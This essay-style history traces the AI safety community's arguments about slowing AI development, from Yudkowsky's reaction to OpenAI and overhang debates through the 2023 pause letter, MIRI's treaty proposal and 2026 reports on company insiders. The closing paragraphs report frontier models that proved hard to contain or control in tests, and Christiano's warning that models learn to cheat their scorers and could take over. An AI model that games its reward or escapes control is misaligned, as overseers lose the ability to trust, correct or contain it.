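Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation. In 2025, according to Big Think, he said of the launch to Ezra Klein, "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

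In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman's ranking is weak evidence because he enjoyed a joke at a critic's expense, but the connections are mostly real. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference helped turn Musk's attention to AI in the year before OpenAI opened. In his 2015 emails, however, Altman gave a different, more ordinary reason for starting the company, that Google was ahead. People also learned how to build AGI from those who worked on GPT-3, not from the warnings about it.

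A 2025 LessWrong post focused on those people. Its writer called Amodei and his colleagues "moderate accelerationists" who had sped up AI at OpenAI, and then again at Anthropic, while describing their work as a contribution to safety. He said he was presenting one side. His best evidence comes from Hao's account of how other companies behaved. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and Jeff Dean, its head of research, urged colleagues to pool their computers and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not do so until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook's researchers asked for similar resources but did not get them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team a billion dollars for such a model without knowing what it would be good for. From this the writer guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by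 at least a few years.

Defenders replied that progress would have been much the same without the safety community. One wrote that several companies were bound to compete eventually, and that each would have claimed a noble purpose whether or not Bostrom had written a book. Someone else pointed out that the industry was investing more than $600 billion a year in AI, against less than $200 million for safety, so a few worried researchers could hardly have changed its speed. The engineer with the written list said that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong, but that he didn't have time to go through them.

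The comparison of budgets is unconvincing, because the industry began spending hundreds of billions after ChatGPT, and the question is what prompted that spending. Somebody would probably have prompted it eventually, but whether that happened in 2022 or 2027 should matter a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time. *What just happened?* adds that when safety-minded researchers at one company said somebody else would build the technology if they didn't, the most likely builders were safety-minded researchers at another company who were saying the same thing. The two groups could have made the prediction false by both declining to build it.

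Some people accepted that they had made AI arrive sooner and thought this was good because it reduced the "overhang". If researchers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever eventually stops holding back can make a very large jump, leaving no time to react. If companies use each improvement as it arrives, progress starts sooner but comes in smaller steps. Christiano argued similarly that avoiding RLHF would only lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then be shocked. He also preferred that training the first transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since that would leave less room to scale it up suddenly.

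The argument that spending more on training now slows later progress depends on some ingredient staying scarce. If the supply of chips were fixed, the spending would use up part of it. But the spending also persuaded chip makers to build more factories and investors to finance more data centres. *What just happened?* describes how people defended speeding up whichever ingredient they were working on by assuming that another would set the limit, while somebody in the community usually had a reason for speeding up that one too. Christiano himself later judged that the overhang had been real, and guessed that its effect was larger than the whole benefit of the extra safety research people would have done if AI had been slower. People who think safety research needs models like GPT-3 to experiment on can agree with him, but for those who expected the answer to come from theory, as MIRI did, faster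 progress simply left fewer years to find it.

### The taboo on slowing down

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". TIME (2023) reported that he put humanity's chance of survival at zero and that he was serious, despite announcing it on April Fools' Day. He was not yet proposing that anyone stop AGI builders.

A LessWrong member called lc proposed something of the kind that month. He argued that if people in the community truly expected AGI to kill everyone, they would be working full-time to persuade researchers at the leading companies to stop, but hardly anybody was. He thought the subject was almost taboo. He also answered the old worry that warnings about AGI attract people who want its power, saying that people at DeepMind and OpenAI already knew about that power. A commenter doubted that this removed the danger, because researchers'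 beliefs about what is possible shape what they try, and anyone who explains why AGI would be dangerous has to explain why it would be powerful. The commenter also warned that a professional campaign might teach researchers to treat every argument about safety as propaganda.

Katja Grace (2022) made the fullest case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. She mocked the community's history in an invented conversation, in which some people try to prevent disaster by designing a godlike machine of perfect goodness and give up after fifteen years. When others suggest trying to stop the dangerous machine instead, the first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and they aren't delusional. Grace complained that the community met enormous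 technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated enormous political difficulties as proof that nothing could be done.

Grace's idea of slowing down included less money for AI in general, moving people from riskier to safer research, and halting particular lines of work until somebody could show they were safe. Dai had listed several similar measures in 2012. Grace added evidence that societies often hold back valuable technologies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning have all moved far more slowly than they could have. Economic pressure is also often weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

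These examples show that a technology can be delayed without a world government. They are a weaker guide to AI, because regulators held back vaccines and nuclear power in industries that already required permission, and no army needs human cloning. In 2022, an AI company needed nobody's permission to train a model, and both armies and businesses wanted the result. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and Grace could point to some success in limiting their spread, though not in getting the first countries that had them to give them up.

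She also thought that people discussing AI risk treated any force that was not zero as if it were unlimited, a habit that explains much of the earlier argument. They saw no value in regulations that would not stop every dangerous project or delays that could not last for ever. Yudkowsky had reasoned this way in 2006, when he sorted strategies and dismissed relinquishment because one defector would ruin it. But a measure that delays most builders by two years is worth something if safety researchers can use the time.

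China was the hardest part for Alexander and for the critics Grace was answering. Alexander extended his question, asking whether people would prefer a Chinese superintelligence in 2048. He thought an agreement with China sounded extremely hard, but when he told AI policy specialists this, they asked whether it was harder than the technical problem of making AI safe, and he conceded the point.

### The pause letter

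In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree quickly. Unlike the signatories of the institute's 2015 letter, they were asking builders to change what they were doing, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all refused to sign.

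Mallaby reports that Hassabis objected fiercely to the call for a pause. Hassabis said that only the signatories would stop, whereas a pause would have to include the whole world, particularly China, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a pause might do harm. Engineers would keep improving chips and data centres during a ten-year moratorium, and by the end a programming prodigy would have the power of a data centre in his parents' garage. There were only a few leading builders at the time, and they all knew one another, but after a moratorium everyone would be "beholden to random actors".

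This is the overhang argument again, and a rough calculation shows that Hassabis exaggerated it. If chips double in power every two years, they become 32 times as powerful in ten. A job that needed a data centre with 100,000 chips would then need about 3,000, still far too many for a garage. Chips would probably improve more slowly during a moratorium, because AI companies pay for much of the improvement. A moratorium could also cover chips. Christiano wrote later in 2023 that a lasting, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk. Hassabis had a stronger case against a voluntary six-month pause, which would have been too short to solve anything and would have left out anyone who disagreed.

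Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that month that governments should shut down all the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improved. He added that if a country refused to join, the others should be willing to destroy its data centres by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

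Yudkowsky had doubted for more than twenty years that AI could be slowed down. In 2002 he demanded that Leitl describe one concrete way to do it, and in 2006 he questioned whether limits on supercomputers would do much good. As late as 2016, when the science writer John Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, he answered in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he could not see how any reasonable law "could delay AI timelines for very long" on a planet where computers were everywhere. He imagined instead putting researchers on an island, on hedge-fund pay, to work on AGI without publishing. He called this a Manhattan Project, as Altman had called his own plan the year before. Both men thought nobody could stop AI, but they disagreed about who should build it.

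Yudkowsky's later view is more reasonable than his earlier one because AGI development became easier to monitor. In 2016 he still thought of AGI as a program that a clever group might write on ordinary machines. By 2023 the leading models came from a few companies using tens of thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find a building full of chips much more easily than a group writing code. His own options had also narrowed. While MIRI still hoped to design a friendly AI itself, delay mattered mainly because it gave MIRI's team more time. Once that hope was gone, the only option left was to stop everyone.

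Two months after the letter, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed it. Hassabis told Mallaby that he would have liked another sentence about the benefits, but he signed because he wanted credible people to reject the claim that there was no risk. He thought this would make it harder to dismiss a debate about safety, including one with governments. In 2012 Armstrong had regarded getting builders to admit the danger as nine tenths of the battle, but by the time of the statement nearly all of them had admitted it and were still accelerating AI development.

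### From a pause to a ban

MIRI acted on Yudkowsky's conclusion in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, announced that it now thought technical research very unlikely to succeed in time and would give priority to policy and public communication. This reversed its 2013 decision to cut back on outreach and concentrate on mathematics. MIRI, which began in 2000 with a plan to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood the subject far better.

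Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to the public in September 2025 in a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than designing it piece by piece, and cannot read its goals from the result or choose them reliably. They proposed an international treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. They chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power would be fatal.

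Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that as computers improve, less able people can build dangerous AI. Similar reasoning can be used to estimate how long such a limit might last. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, it will need about 100 after ten years and fewer than eight after roughly 14. A treaty that also discouraged research into better methods would last longer because the number would fall more slowly. On these invented figures, the ban would give safety researchers somewhat more than a decade. That would not solve the problem, but it is the kind of finite gain that Grace accused the community of ignoring.

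The proposal also gives the Institute's position an honesty it had lacked. In 2012, critics had called it hypocritical to ask others to stop while planning to build the machine yourself. MIRI no longer planned to build it, so builders could not raise that objection. They could still object that the ban requires governments to enforce it against one another by threatening to bomb, and that it requires people who doubt that disaster is certain to risk war because of an argument they don't accept.

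### Builders in favour of slowing down

By 2026 some company leaders were saying publicly that AI development should slow down. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over these remarks. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026), the plaintiffs regarded the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sold. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

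The suit raises a problem the community had hardly considered. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, which had been the builders' excuse since 2002. If several slow down together, they may be breaking antitrust laws, which bar competitors from agreeing to limit production. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government rule that applied to every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement. Yudkowsky and Hassabis, who disagreed about most things in 2023, had both said that a voluntary pause by a few signatories was not enough.

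Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the faults could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

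Alexander and others had argued that safety-minded people should be in the room when a company reached this point, and some now were. They knew things about the models that no outside critic could have known, and the public learned of the danger because some of them talked. It was less clear that they could decide anything. Amodei could not delay GPT-3 even as a vice-president of OpenAI. Still, the companies now depended on a few thousand people who could easily find other work, and a large group of them refusing to continue would be harder to replace than Rotblat alone.

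That month Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, named after Geoffrey Hinton. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that he told the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano, who had helped invent one of the main ways of scoring models, said that training rewards them for high scores and that they are learning to cheat the people and programs that do the scoring instead of giving real help.
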